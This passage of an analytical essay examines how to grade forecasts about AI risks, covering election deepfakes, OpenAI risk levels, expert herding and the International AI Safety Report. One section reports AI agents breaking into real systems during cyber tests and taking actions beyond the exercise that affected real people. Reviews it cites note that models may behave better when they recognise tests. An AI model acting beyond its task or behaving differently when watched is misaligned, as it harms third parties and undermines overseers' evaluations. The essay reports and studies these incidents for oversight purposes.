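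Graders can instead look at smaller events, such as a model reaching a danger threshold or an AI agent breaking into a real system. These events test only the early steps of an argument about catastrophe.

Harms are also recorded less reliably than benchmark scores. Nobody keeps a complete register of deceived voters or AI-assisted break-ins, and the most successful deceptions are the least likely to be discovered. A rising count may reflect more harm or just more people looking for it.

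### Prevented harm or false alarm?

A warning usually describes what will happen if nobody acts. If people do act and the harm doesn't happen, the person who gave the warning can say it worked, and a critic can say there was never any danger.

The outcome alone can't show whether a warning was right, because precautions may have prevented the harm. The better the precautions work, the less the absence of harm tells us about the warning. Suppose that if a warning is right, the chance of harm is 60% without precautions and 10% with them, and that if it is a false alarm, the chance is 2% either way. If no harm follows, the evidence favours "false alarm" by 98 to 40, or about 2.5 to 1, when nobody took precautions, but by only 98 to 90, or about 1.1 to 1, when people did.

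A grader therefore needs other evidence.

| Where to look | Points to a prevented harm | Points to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Places or periods without the precaution | The harm occurs there | No harm there either |
| Attempts to cause the harm | The precaution stops serious attempts | Hardly anyone tries |
| Other ways to cause the same harm | The precaution closes the only practical route | Other routes stay open, but little harm follows |
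| Timing | The harm falls when the precaution starts and returns when it lapses | No change |

The evidence on biological weapons is still patchy. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build them. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei wrote that the company had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for this purpose. That suggests the danger isn't imaginary, but it doesn't show that any of these people would have succeeded, and the statement comes from a company defending its record.

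There is also an accidental comparison without the precaution. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Searching those chats for serious attempts to get help with a bioweapon would help a little, but Anthropic's contractors are probably much less likely than anonymous users to want one.

### GPT-2 and the 2024 elections

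In 2019 OpenAI held back the most capable versions of GPT-2, an early language model, partly because people might use them to produce misinformation. When Meta openly released its far more powerful LLaMA models in 2023, news outlets again reported fears of a flood of false content, according to *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Kapoor and Narayanan had still seen no evidence of large-scale voter persuasion with LLaMA or any other language model when they wrote about the 2024 elections.

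This comparison is useful because the precaution was no longer in place. If OpenAI's caution had been preventing widespread misinformation, that misinformation should have appeared once the public had much stronger models. The misinformation warning about GPT-2 therefore looks like a false alarm, at least up to 2024.

Holding the model back may still have been reasonable. If OpenAI saw a 5% chance of serious harm that a delay would prevent, the delay was worthwhile as long as the harm would have been more than twenty times as bad as the delay.

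Similar fears returned before the 2024 elections, now mainly about deepfakes, which are AI-made images, videos or recordings that imitate real people. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and warned that AI was amplifying it. Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases of AI use that WIRED magazine had collected from that year's elections worldwide and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice openly used a cloned version of it to read out typed messages.

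For the other 39 cases, they estimated that making similar content without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars each. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which found that "cheap fakes", such as misleading edits made without AI, appeared seven times more often than AI-generated content in misinformation about the American election.

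People who wanted to deceive voters mostly used easy substitutes for AI fakes, such as cutting a word out of a real speech. Filters on AI systems couldn't stop these edits, which are the best evidence against the idea that precautions prevented a disaster.

Deterrence may explain part of the result. Before the New Hampshire primary, voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the recording took 20 minutes and cost one dollar to make. The consultant who commissioned it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the scheme. If the penalties did discourage imitators, that would be a success for ordinary election law, since the rules against such calls were years old and applied with or without AI.

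#### How good is the count?

Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse, so they were grading their own prediction. They also judged for themselves which cases were deceptive and what a substitute would cost. They did correct an earlier version that said most of the uses were not deceptive, when the correct figure was exactly half.

The list they used is incomplete and has at least one mistake: WIRED had recorded a video with a hired actor as AI-generated. A convincing fake that nobody exposed would be missing from it. The German Marshall Fund's list is longer, partly because it starts in September 2023, but its 133 entries are still few for a year of elections around the world. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used another database and also found that only a fraction of political deepfakes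 are deceptive.

Deepfakes can also do harm in ways other than fooling voters. One researcher told PolitiFact that they seemed quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point to fake sexual images and to politicians who dismiss real recordings as AI-generated. Someone who warned about these harms would not lose points just because few voters were fooled.

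The popular fear that deepfakes would overwhelm an election was exaggerated for 2024. The World Economic Forum's statement is harder to mark wrong, because the Forum ranked misinformation against other risks without predicting how much damage it would do. The 2024 result applies only to that year's AI systems.

Graders can easily attach such a verdict to the wrong document. A post on Second Thoughts quoted one of the AI 2027 forecasters as admitting that AI propaganda had been less effective than feared, and treated this as a comment on AI 2027. The forecaster replied that he had meant a scenario he wrote in 2021. AI 2027 hardly mentions propaganda before mid-2026, so the miss should count against the 2021 scenario.

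Respondents to AI Digest's survey for 2025 also overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. They misjudged people's reaction to AI, so the error is not evidence that AI was less dangerous than they thought.

### The danger levels that OpenAI raised

Respondents to the same survey forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels in its Preparedness Framework, a 2023 document that rates several dangers as low, medium, high or critical. Epoch AI published the median forecasts and the results, which together determine the Brier scores.

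| Risk area and change | Median probability | Result in 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | Void | – |

The three scores average 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. Three related questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but the weapons question is informative because many respondents explained their reasoning.

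A model could reach OpenAI's "high" level either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, meaningful help in creating a known one. Many respondents argued that truly new threats would be difficult for AI, and Epoch AI thinks they were right, but they were wrong about the help for beginners. Because either condition was enough, the probability of reaching "high" was at least as high as that of the more likely condition, so a good argument against the first was not a reason to answer 30%.

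Complacency about AI doesn't explain the error, since three quarters of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance that machines able to do every human task would lead to something as bad as human extinction. People who worry about AI in general can evidently still underestimate a particular danger. Epoch AI also mentions a separate study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with biology.

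However, a higher risk level reflects OpenAI's judgement of what its models can do, not harm that has occurred, so the result doesn't test any forecast about attacks. The outcome also depended partly on how OpenAI would behave. Some respondents may have expected it to avoid the embarrassment of raising the level, while a cautious company could raise it before being sure that its models warranted it.

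The company also controls the scale. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so the question about persuasion has no answer. Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). There can be good reasons for such changes, but a grader should save a copy of the definitions on the day of the forecast.

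### When AI agents broke into real systems

The survey's respondents also underestimated AI's hacking skill in their Cybench forecast. In 2026, AI agents entered real computer systems without permission, a pattern METR's president described to a United States Senate subcommittee in September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The 2025 survey asked about risk levels, not incidents, so it can't show how many forecasters expected this. General warnings that agents might exceed their instructions look more accurate than they did a year ago, but most can't be scored numerically because they gave no date or probability.

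The number of known incidents depends heavily on the search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and in July disclosed three cases in which its models had gained access to outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected the models to the real internet. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case that the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million records, using a filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found the same four cases and no others as serious.

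The wider search found all four cases again, which is somewhat reassuring. A search that detects only half of such cases would find all four about 6% of the time, but one that detects 80% would do so 41% of the time, so the wider search could still have missed a few. Anthropic also knew about the four cases when it designed the search, which makes finding them weaker evidence.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute produced a much higher rate. The institute gave the model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's own search found three cases in 141,000 records. The institute tested one model on one exercise and counted any such action, while Anthropic searched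 mixed records for break-ins. In both settings, the models lacked the cybersecurity safeguards of released models, so neither rate describes ordinary use.

Anthropic's first public account of the break-ins was too reassuring. According to a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reprints, the company wrote to Congress that the break-ins were best understood as the result of a faulty set-up "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later retreated from this claim. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning that the models acted against their developers' intentions. The models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

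In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models "very low", and in August it raised this to "low", as The Next Web reported. The fourth break-in had happened in January, but in February the company didn't know about it because it had overlooked the evidence in its own records. One break-in doesn't refute a rating about catastrophes, but the missed evidence is relevant to whether the February rating was reasonable.

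### A verdict that was right for another reason

Nobody can wait for a catastrophe to test a claim that a risk is low, but outside experts can grade the argument for the claim. METR has done this several times. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by two earlier models was very low but not negligible.

The August 2026 claim depends on a series of probabilities expressed in words. One is that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four lines of evidence, including its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. It rates the danger as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each.

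Four moderate reasons make a stronger case together if they are independent. Suppose each alone would cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a third. Four independent reasons would cut the odds by a factor of 81, but if they all share a weakness, the factor could be little more than three. One possible shared weakness is that models recognise tests and behave better during them, which Anthropic lists among its report's limitations.

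Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published the review as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

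A simple "correct" would hide this disagreement, which matters a great deal for the next model. The risk can be written as a product:

Risk = chance that the model is able × chance that it tries, if able × chance that safeguards fail, if it tries

Here are two invented ways to reach the same low figure.

| | Able | Tries | Safeguards fail | Risk | Risk once a model is certainly able |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
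| Trust in training and safeguards | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Trust in limited ability | 0.1% | 20% | 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |

Both analysts would call today's risk low, but as models improve, their forecasts grow to differ by a factor of a hundred. A verdict based on models' limited abilities soon goes out of date, so a grader should record the reason with the grade.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed passages. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say its comments changed none of their conclusions.

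METR had much wider access for a later review of a different risk, that AI might speed up AI research dangerously. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models of mid-July, but thought these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Claims about a threshold are easier to grade than claims about a catastrophe, because people can already look for evidence that it has been crossed.

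The word "low" remains a problem because a move from "very low" to "low" could mean a change from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 or from 1% to 5%, and these call for very different reactions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that AI companies' claims about loss of control are far too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers can also judge the investigators. Her advice applies to reviews by METR, her employer.

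### Do good short-range forecasters know more about catastrophe?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 allowed a first test of whether people who forecast near events well also agree about distant dangers, in which case readers could simply trust them. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

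These results support neither the popular argument that the best forecasters have shown fears of catastrophe to be exaggerated nor the popular argument that the people who worry most are better forecasters. The experts' better record on AI benchmarks comes from four related questions, so it isn't enough to support the second argument.

But the finding doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for distant risks. Luck affects accuracy on 38 questions, and luck hides real correlations. The usual approximation is:

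Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the accuracy scores × reliability of the risk estimates)

Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that isn't noise. If it were 0.3 for the accuracy scores and 0.8 for the risk estimates, a true correlation of 0.3 would produce an observed correlation of about 0.15. That is about the smallest correlation a study with 169 people can distinguish from zero, so a moderate link could easily have gone unnoticed.

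The questions were also a poor match for the risks. Many concerned the price of hydrogen, carbon capture or events that were unlikely to happen within three years. Someone can be good at extending such trends without having any special insight into whether an AI system would one day resist human control. Even a strong correlation would show what good forecasters believe about 2100 without showing whether they are right.

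More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1. Most of the tournament's forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2030 were very low, so if none happens by then, that will barely show whose forecasts were better on the question that divides participants most.

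## Why do experts and institutions seldom grade themselves?

The best evidence on how experts treat their own failed forecasts comes from politics. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking political experts for predictions, and he checked them for almost twenty years. Collins notes in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock had recently gained tenure when he started. Few researchers without tenure could wait that long for a result.

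Tetlock published the findings in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions on subjects such as the growth of emerging markets and the risk of war between states. The experts were wary of taking part, so Tetlock had to promise them anonymity.

### Excuses, memory and fame

Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than simple rules that predicted more of the same. The experts were also overconfident. Tetlock said in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that events they gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time.

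Experts whose forecasts failed could avoid admitting it by saying that the event had almost happened, or that it would still happen later. Tetlock and colleagues call these the close-call and off-on-timing defences. Experts who had predicted what would follow from a policy "all else equal" could also say that something else had changed, as it always does outside a laboratory. *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* reports a separate set of studies that tracked experts' reactions in real time as such conditional forecasts seemed to succeed or fail.

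These excuses are sometimes correct. Someone who predicted that AI would solve a Millennium problem in 2025 can fairly say that only the date was wrong, since it happened nine months later. But they could have said the same at the end of 2025, when nobody knew whether it would happen, so an expert who uses the timing excuse should give a new date. An expert who uses the close-call excuse to claim some credit for a forecast that nearly came true should also lose some credit for one that nearly failed. A grader can check whether the expert ever admits that a success was a close call.

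Some failures to admit error are not deliberate. Tetlock found hindsight bias among the experts, so some of them may have sincerely believed they had seen events coming. Experts who strongly disliked open questions were especially likely to overrate their long-range forecasts in their own field and to resist admitting mistakes.

Fame makes the problem worse. The World Bank's *(Not) predicting the future* quotes Louis Menand's summary of Tetlock's book, that experts' accuracy tends to fall as their confidence and renown rise. Tetlock's explanation is that a television producer would rather book a guest who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia than one who expects little to change. Choosing guests this way favours overconfident people, even if fame itself doesn't change anyone's judgement. The best-known experts would then have the most to lose from a published record of their accuracy.

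It is unclear how much of this applies to AI experts. Tetlock's participants forecast anonymously and for no prize, so they may not have tried very hard. Forecasting may also be a small part of an expert's work. In a reply published with Gardner and Tetlock's essay, the economist John Cochrane compared asking an economist about next quarter's unemployment to asking a tornado researcher whether it will rain at the weekend. He wrote that economists mostly study what a policy would change. Many AI researchers could say something similar, and someone who makes forecasts only when a journalist asks has little reason to keep a list of them.

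### Why vague claims are safer

An expert who writes that AI "might" cause mass unemployment by 2030 can take credit if it does and point to the word "might" if it doesn't. Honest experts have a reason to be vague too. The public often judges them on a single event, which isn't enough to distinguish bad judgement from bad luck, as Friedman (2025) explains in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*. An expert who correctly gives a widely reported event a 70% chance still has a 30% chance of looking wrong, and most readers will never see that expert's other forecasts.

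### Why it can pay to repeat what others say

Experts can also protect their reputations by agreeing with each other. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who care about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore what they privately know, which economists call reputational herding.

In a simple example, Dora and then Emil must say publicly whether AI will reach some milestone this year. Before either of them looks into it, everyone thinks there is a 60% chance that it won't. Half of all forecasters are skilled and have private evidence that points to the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half have evidence that is right 50% of the time. Nobody knows who is skilled, including the forecasters themselves, so any one forecaster's evidence has a 70% chance of being right.

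Dora's evidence suggests that the milestone won't arrive, and she says so. This raises the chance that it won't from 60% to 78%. Emil's evidence points the other way, which brings the chance back down to 60%. If listeners take forecasts at face value, they will later put the chance that a forecaster is skilled at 64% if the forecast was right and 17% if it was wrong.

| Emil says | His reputation if the milestone doesn't arrive (60% chance) | His reputation if it arrives (40% chance) | Expected reputation |
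|---|---|---|---|
| "It won't arrive" | 64% | 17% | 45% |
| "It will arrive" | 17% | 64% | 36% |

Emil does better by repeating Dora's forecast. He also thinks the milestone probably won't arrive, so he isn't lying about his best guess. But the public hears two experts agree and never learns that their evidence was evenly split. A third forecaster would face the same choice, so many matching forecasts could rest on Dora's evidence alone.

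Asking for probabilities and scoring them would help. Emil's honest answer is a 60% chance that the milestone won't arrive, which reveals that his evidence conflicted with Dora's. To make it look consistent with hers, he would have to say 89%, which would worsen his expected Brier score by about 0.08.

Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required skilled people to make the same mistakes. If skilled people all see part of the same truth, they will sometimes all be misled together, so being wrong in company damages a reputation less than being wrong alone. Inés Moreno de Barreda's *Reputational Herding* calls this "share the blame". Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, proved that herding doesn't require shared mistakes except in special cases. The example with Dora and Emil follows their version, in which each forecaster's errors are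 independent.

The model is about making forecasts, so applying it to grading them is conjecture, though plausible. An expert who was wrong along with everyone else can say that nobody saw it coming, and would lose some of that protection by publishing a personal record. Similar forecasts don't prove herding, however, because people who read the same evidence can honestly reach the same conclusion.

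### Companies

A company can benefit from a forecast long before anyone can grade it. If investors believe that AI will soon do most office work, the company can raise money now and keep it even if the forecast fails. Warnings can be profitable too, because they make a product sound powerful and may lead to regulations that large companies can afford to comply with more easily than small ones.

It is hard to show that such motives shaped any particular claim. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, notes that both companies called for a global slowdown, released flagship models and filed to go public within the same two weeks. Either marketing or sincere concern could explain this. A company that sincerely feared a race would want its competitors to slow down with it, and might keep racing until they did.

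The legal incentives are easier to see, since a company that warns investors of a danger is harder to sue if it occurs. The company therefore has good reason to list every risk and almost none to say which are likely. Anthropic's filing has about 69,800 words on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. These risks include the chance that its own technology could endanger humanity. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. Even the risks to investors are very hard to grade when they are listed without probabilities.

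Employers can also limit what their staff say. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a scenario about the next five years of AI, and promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond. He joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he was limited in how far he could speculate publicly while he worked there, and the sequel didn't appear. He published AI 2027 with his new organisation a year after he left. For about two years, the public got no new scenario to grade from a forecaster who had an unusually good record and inside knowledge of a leading AI company.

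The evidence on OpenAI's economic research is more disputed. The economist Tom Cunningham left the company in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* cites a WIRED report, based on unnamed sources, that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. OpenAI has since advertised a programme that supports outside economists in "bold, independent inquiry" into AI's effects. The programme's existence alone doesn't settle the accusation, but it would be a good answer if it published findings that hurt the company.

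Staff turnover also makes self-grading harder. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI were still there. When the people who wrote a claim have left, their successors may not know what it meant, and they gain nothing by taking responsibility for someone else's mistake.

### Official reports

International reports on AI have some of the same problems, and others that come from being official. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) described the British-led project that became the *International AI Safety Report*. The project's first mandate was for one year, and nobody had decided which organisation would run it afterwards. The series continued, but people who don't know whether there will be a next edition have little reason to write claims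 that could be checked in it.

The subject matter can also change between editions. The first report covered only the risks of advanced general-purpose AI, although many governments cared at least as much about the benefits. Ireland's representative dissented because the tone seemed "excessively negative". If a later edition changes topics to satisfy such critics, old claims can disappear without anyone deciding to drop them.

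When a report has many authors, it is harder to say who was wrong. When governments met in 2021 to approve the summary of an IPCC climate report, Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally". *Uncertainty* describes the compromise, which kept the word but replaced "climate system" with "atmosphere, ocean, and land". The chapter also calls the IPCC's formal uncertainty language protective, and suggests that authors use more of it partly because they expect questions from governments. If a negotiated sentence turned out to be wrong, each party could say it had wanted something else. Pouget and colleagues think political pressure is a particular danger when authors assign likelihoods, which a grader needs.

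This argument is weaker for the AI report, because Britain gave the chair full control over the text and the national representatives could only comment or dissent. The chair is therefore clearly responsible for the wording and could agree to have it graded.

Lack of money is probably a smaller obstacle than it seems. Gardner and Tetlock observe that governments and companies spend enormous sums on forecasting but little or nothing on checking its accuracy. Bosse and colleagues needed 13 minutes per question with help from AI. At that rate, someone could resolve a hundred clear claims in about 22 hours. Vague claims take longer, but a few weeks of work is a small expense for an international project. A likelier explanation, though a conjecture, is that nobody is responsible for checking old claims.

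#### Missed dangers and false alarms

The people who write about risks may also expect much more blame for missing a danger than for raising a false alarm. If so, they should issue a warning whenever

p × blame for a missed danger > (1 − p) × blame for a false alarm

where p is the chance that the danger is real. If a missed danger brings nine times as much blame, they should warn about anything with a chance above 10%. Suppose they issue 20 warnings, each with a 15% chance of being right. On average, 17 will be false alarms. The policy was sensible, but a headline would say that the experts were wrong 85% of the time, so they have a strong reason not to publish the count. They could avoid this by stating the 15% in advance.

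Blame doesn't always push official authors towards more warnings. Critics have accused the IPCC of being too optimistic for the sake of political agreement, and its 2007 report left out the rapid flow of ice from the polar ice sheets, although it noted the omission. A scorecard that covers only a report's predictions would miss such an omission. Graders who want to detect missed dangers also need a list of what went wrong to compare with the report.

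### Do readers want accuracy records?

Experts might publish their records if readers demanded them, but few readers do. In another reply to Gardner and Tetlock, the economist Robin Hanson described trying to sell companies internal markets in which employees forecast sales and completion dates. The companies usually accepted that these forecasts were cheap and more accurate, but still weren't interested. A reporter told him that a large media company in Washington had abandoned a project to collect pundits' track records, supposedly because readers didn't care. These are anecdotes, one of them second-hand, but they fit the experience of television pundits who, according to Priceonomics, faced no consequences for embarrassing predictions. Some people told Tetlock it was naive to assume that political analysts were trying to be accurate.

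Hanson suspects that people use forecasts for purposes other than accuracy. Readers enjoy associating themselves with impressive thinkers, and managers need confident predictions to keep support for a project. People often look for someone to blame when a project fails, so managers also avoid creating a record that a respected colleague had doubts. Gardner and Tetlock write that the economist Kenneth Arrow discovered during the Second World War that the army's month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless. His superiors replied that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes".

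Experts lose nothing by keeping their track records private, because readers rarely treat silence as a bad sign. Hanson makes the same point by comparing cultures in which people arrive on time with cultures in which they don't. Both have accurate clocks, but only people in the punctual cultures think less of someone who is late. If readers did treat silence as a bad sign, nearly every expert would have to publish. Suppose four experts have been right 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of the time. While none of them publishes, a reader can only assume the average, 65%, so the best two gain by revealing their records. The reader then assumes 55% for the other two, so the third expert gains by publishing as well. Only the expert with the worst record stays silent, and readers can infer that from the silence.

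Admitting an error, by contrast, can hurt experts for years. More than a decade after *Expert Political Judgment* came out, the British politician Michael Gove cited it to dismiss the many experts who opposed leaving the European Union. The book doesn't support him because, as Collins puts it, "While experts are bad, others are worse." People can also hold an admission against the wrong forecast, as Second Thoughts did when it treated Kokotajlo's 2021 overestimate of AI propaganda as a flaw in AI 2027.

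### Why do some people grade themselves anyway?

If these incentives explain why experts seldom grade themselves, people who do grade themselves should face different ones, and most of them do. In some countries, the law requires official budget forecasters to evaluate their forecasts. Weather forecasters make explicit predictions and find out within days whether they were right. Gardner and Tetlock rank them among the best calibrated professions that researchers have studied.

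The State of AI Report comes from an investor, whose income depends far more on choosing good companies than on ten yearly predictions. A wrong prediction therefore costs the investor little income, and grading the predictions gives readers a reason to return each year. This explanation is conjecture, but it fits with the predictions falling due within twelve months, while readers still remember them.

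The AI 2027 forecasters are harder to explain, because they published a mixed grade of their own work even though they want to influence policy and a bad grade could weaken their argument. They probably did so because their reputation already depended on accuracy. People took AI 2027 seriously largely because Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had held up well, so he had seen the benefit of a good record. Forecasters who volunteer to be graded are therefore probably better than average, and their scores probably overstate how accurate AI experts are in general.

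Public scoring may also make people more careful. In the forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies began in 2011, Tetlock's team won by a wide margin, and its forecasters showed very little overconfidence, unlike the anonymous experts in his earlier study. But the team also trained its forecasters and put the best 2% into elite groups, so scoring can't explain the whole difference.

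#### Is self-grading just another way to look good?

Sceptics can reply that people who grade themselves are managing their reputations like everyone else. Astral Codex Ten's writer, for example, was helping to promote AI 2027 when reviewing the 2021 scenario, and a glowing review of the earlier scenario was useful publicity for the new one. The review begins "He got it all right", then corrects this to "not literally all" and lists the errors. The scenario had the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024, but this happened in late 2022. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than predicted, and the predicted rise in AI propaganda didn't happen.

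The sceptics are right about the motive. But the review is useful because it specifies the errors and anyone can compare the old scenario with events. The same is true of the State of AI Report, whose generous verdicts made little difference to its overall record. Kurzweil's claim of 86% was far more misleading, but outsiders could show this because his predictions were in print. A self-assessment that gives only a percentage, or a remark in an interview that a prediction was "absolutely true", deserves much less trust.

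Outside graders have motives too. A rival may want to embarrass a company, a journalist needs a story, and a researcher may have a theory to defend. Gardner and Tetlock opened their essay on the limits of prediction by observing that The Economist's forecast for 2011 had missed the Arab uprisings, the Japanese earthquake and the killing of Osama bin Laden. They admitted that, as far as they knew, nobody else had predicted these either. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita objected that one bad year, chosen afterwards, can't show whether The Economist forecasts worse than its competitors.

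Gardner and Tetlock would like an independent centre to keep a running tally of forecasters' accuracy. Both sides of a debate would agree in advance on what evidence would prove them wrong. They expect the hardest part to be finding a judge whom even the losing side considers fair.

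## What happens when the International AI Safety Report is graded?

The *International AI Safety Report* is public, so anyone can grade it without waiting for an independent centre. The series began with the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which came out six months after governments commissioned it. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote in the foreword that "feedback is precious". The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025, and the second in February 2026.

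Two shorter Key Updates came out between the full editions. In the foreword to the October 2025 update, Bengio explained that a single yearly publication couldn't keep up with the field (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025), an article summarising that update, added that people get used to new abilities so quickly that it becomes "difficult to maintain calibrated views of capability growth rates". This is also a reason to grade past claims, since a record of what experts used to expect would help people keep their views calibrated.

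### How the series looks back

Near the front of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list seven key developments since the previous edition, and each section includes a passage on updates. Most of these passages report news. For example, the labour section adds studies from Denmark and the United States, and the section on cyberattacks describes better results in hacking competitions. The updates on the eight risks don't quote what the previous edition expected, so readers can't tell whether the news was a surprise.

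In the section on future capabilities, Bengio and colleagues do compare the previous edition with events, writing that developments have "largely remained consistent with the rapid AI progress trajectories outlined in that Report". As evidence, they cite more capable and affordable systems, wider use, and hundreds of billions of dollars of planned investment in data centres.

This sentence is hard to use as a grade because it doesn't give the probability that the previous edition assigned to rapid progress, and "largely" leaves unclear what didn't fit. Writers who outline several paths will nearly always find that events followed one of them.

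Some of the key developments come closer to a record that could be graded. According to one entry, AI agents can reliably complete software tasks that take a human about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A grader would also need to know what figure the writers had expected.

### Nine statements, as an illustration

The table shows grades for nine statements from the October article, the November update and the 2026 edition. The November update, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covers safeguards and risk management.

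The exercise is only an illustration. The nine statements are varied but were not chosen at random, and no second grader has checked the verdicts. The statements also can't show how the interim report or the first full edition has held up. A full audit should start with those older texts, because more time has passed in which to check their forecasts. The interim report's forecast of training compute, for instance, runs to the end of 2026.

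| Statement | Published | Method | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Open-weight models lag less than a year behind leading closed-weight models" | November 2025 | Evidence at the time | Correct |
| "AI will enhance cybercrime effectiveness by 2027" (95% to 100%) | October 2025 | Brier and log scores | Probably correct, but very easy |
| 50% chance that AI will "achieve 55% accuracy by 2027" on FrontierMath | February 2026 | Quantile loss | Much too slow |
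| If the trend continues, AI could complete "hours-long software projects by 2027–2028" | February 2026 | Comparison with the trend | Early, or void |
| "reliable automation of long or complex tasks remains infeasible" | February 2026 | Evidence at the time | Fair, but soon out of date |
| AI can help with cyberattacks but "cannot yet execute them autonomously" | February 2026 | Evidence at the time | Doubtful |
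| Studies suggest AI can give "substantially more weapons development assistance than the internet alone" | February 2026 | Evidence at the time | Fair, on thin evidence |
| "Early evidence shows no effect on overall employment" | February 2026 | Evidence at the time | Fair, but slightly overstated |
| "progress could slow or plateau", continue at current rates or accelerate | February 2026 | None | Impossible to grade |

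### Mathematics, software and open models

The FrontierMath forecast is the clearest miss. The best score was about 41% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. A Brier score can't show the error because a 50% forecast gets the same score whatever happens. But if a grader treats 55% as the experts' median forecast for the best score in 2027, the quantile loss is already 0.5 × (94 − 55), or 19.5 points.

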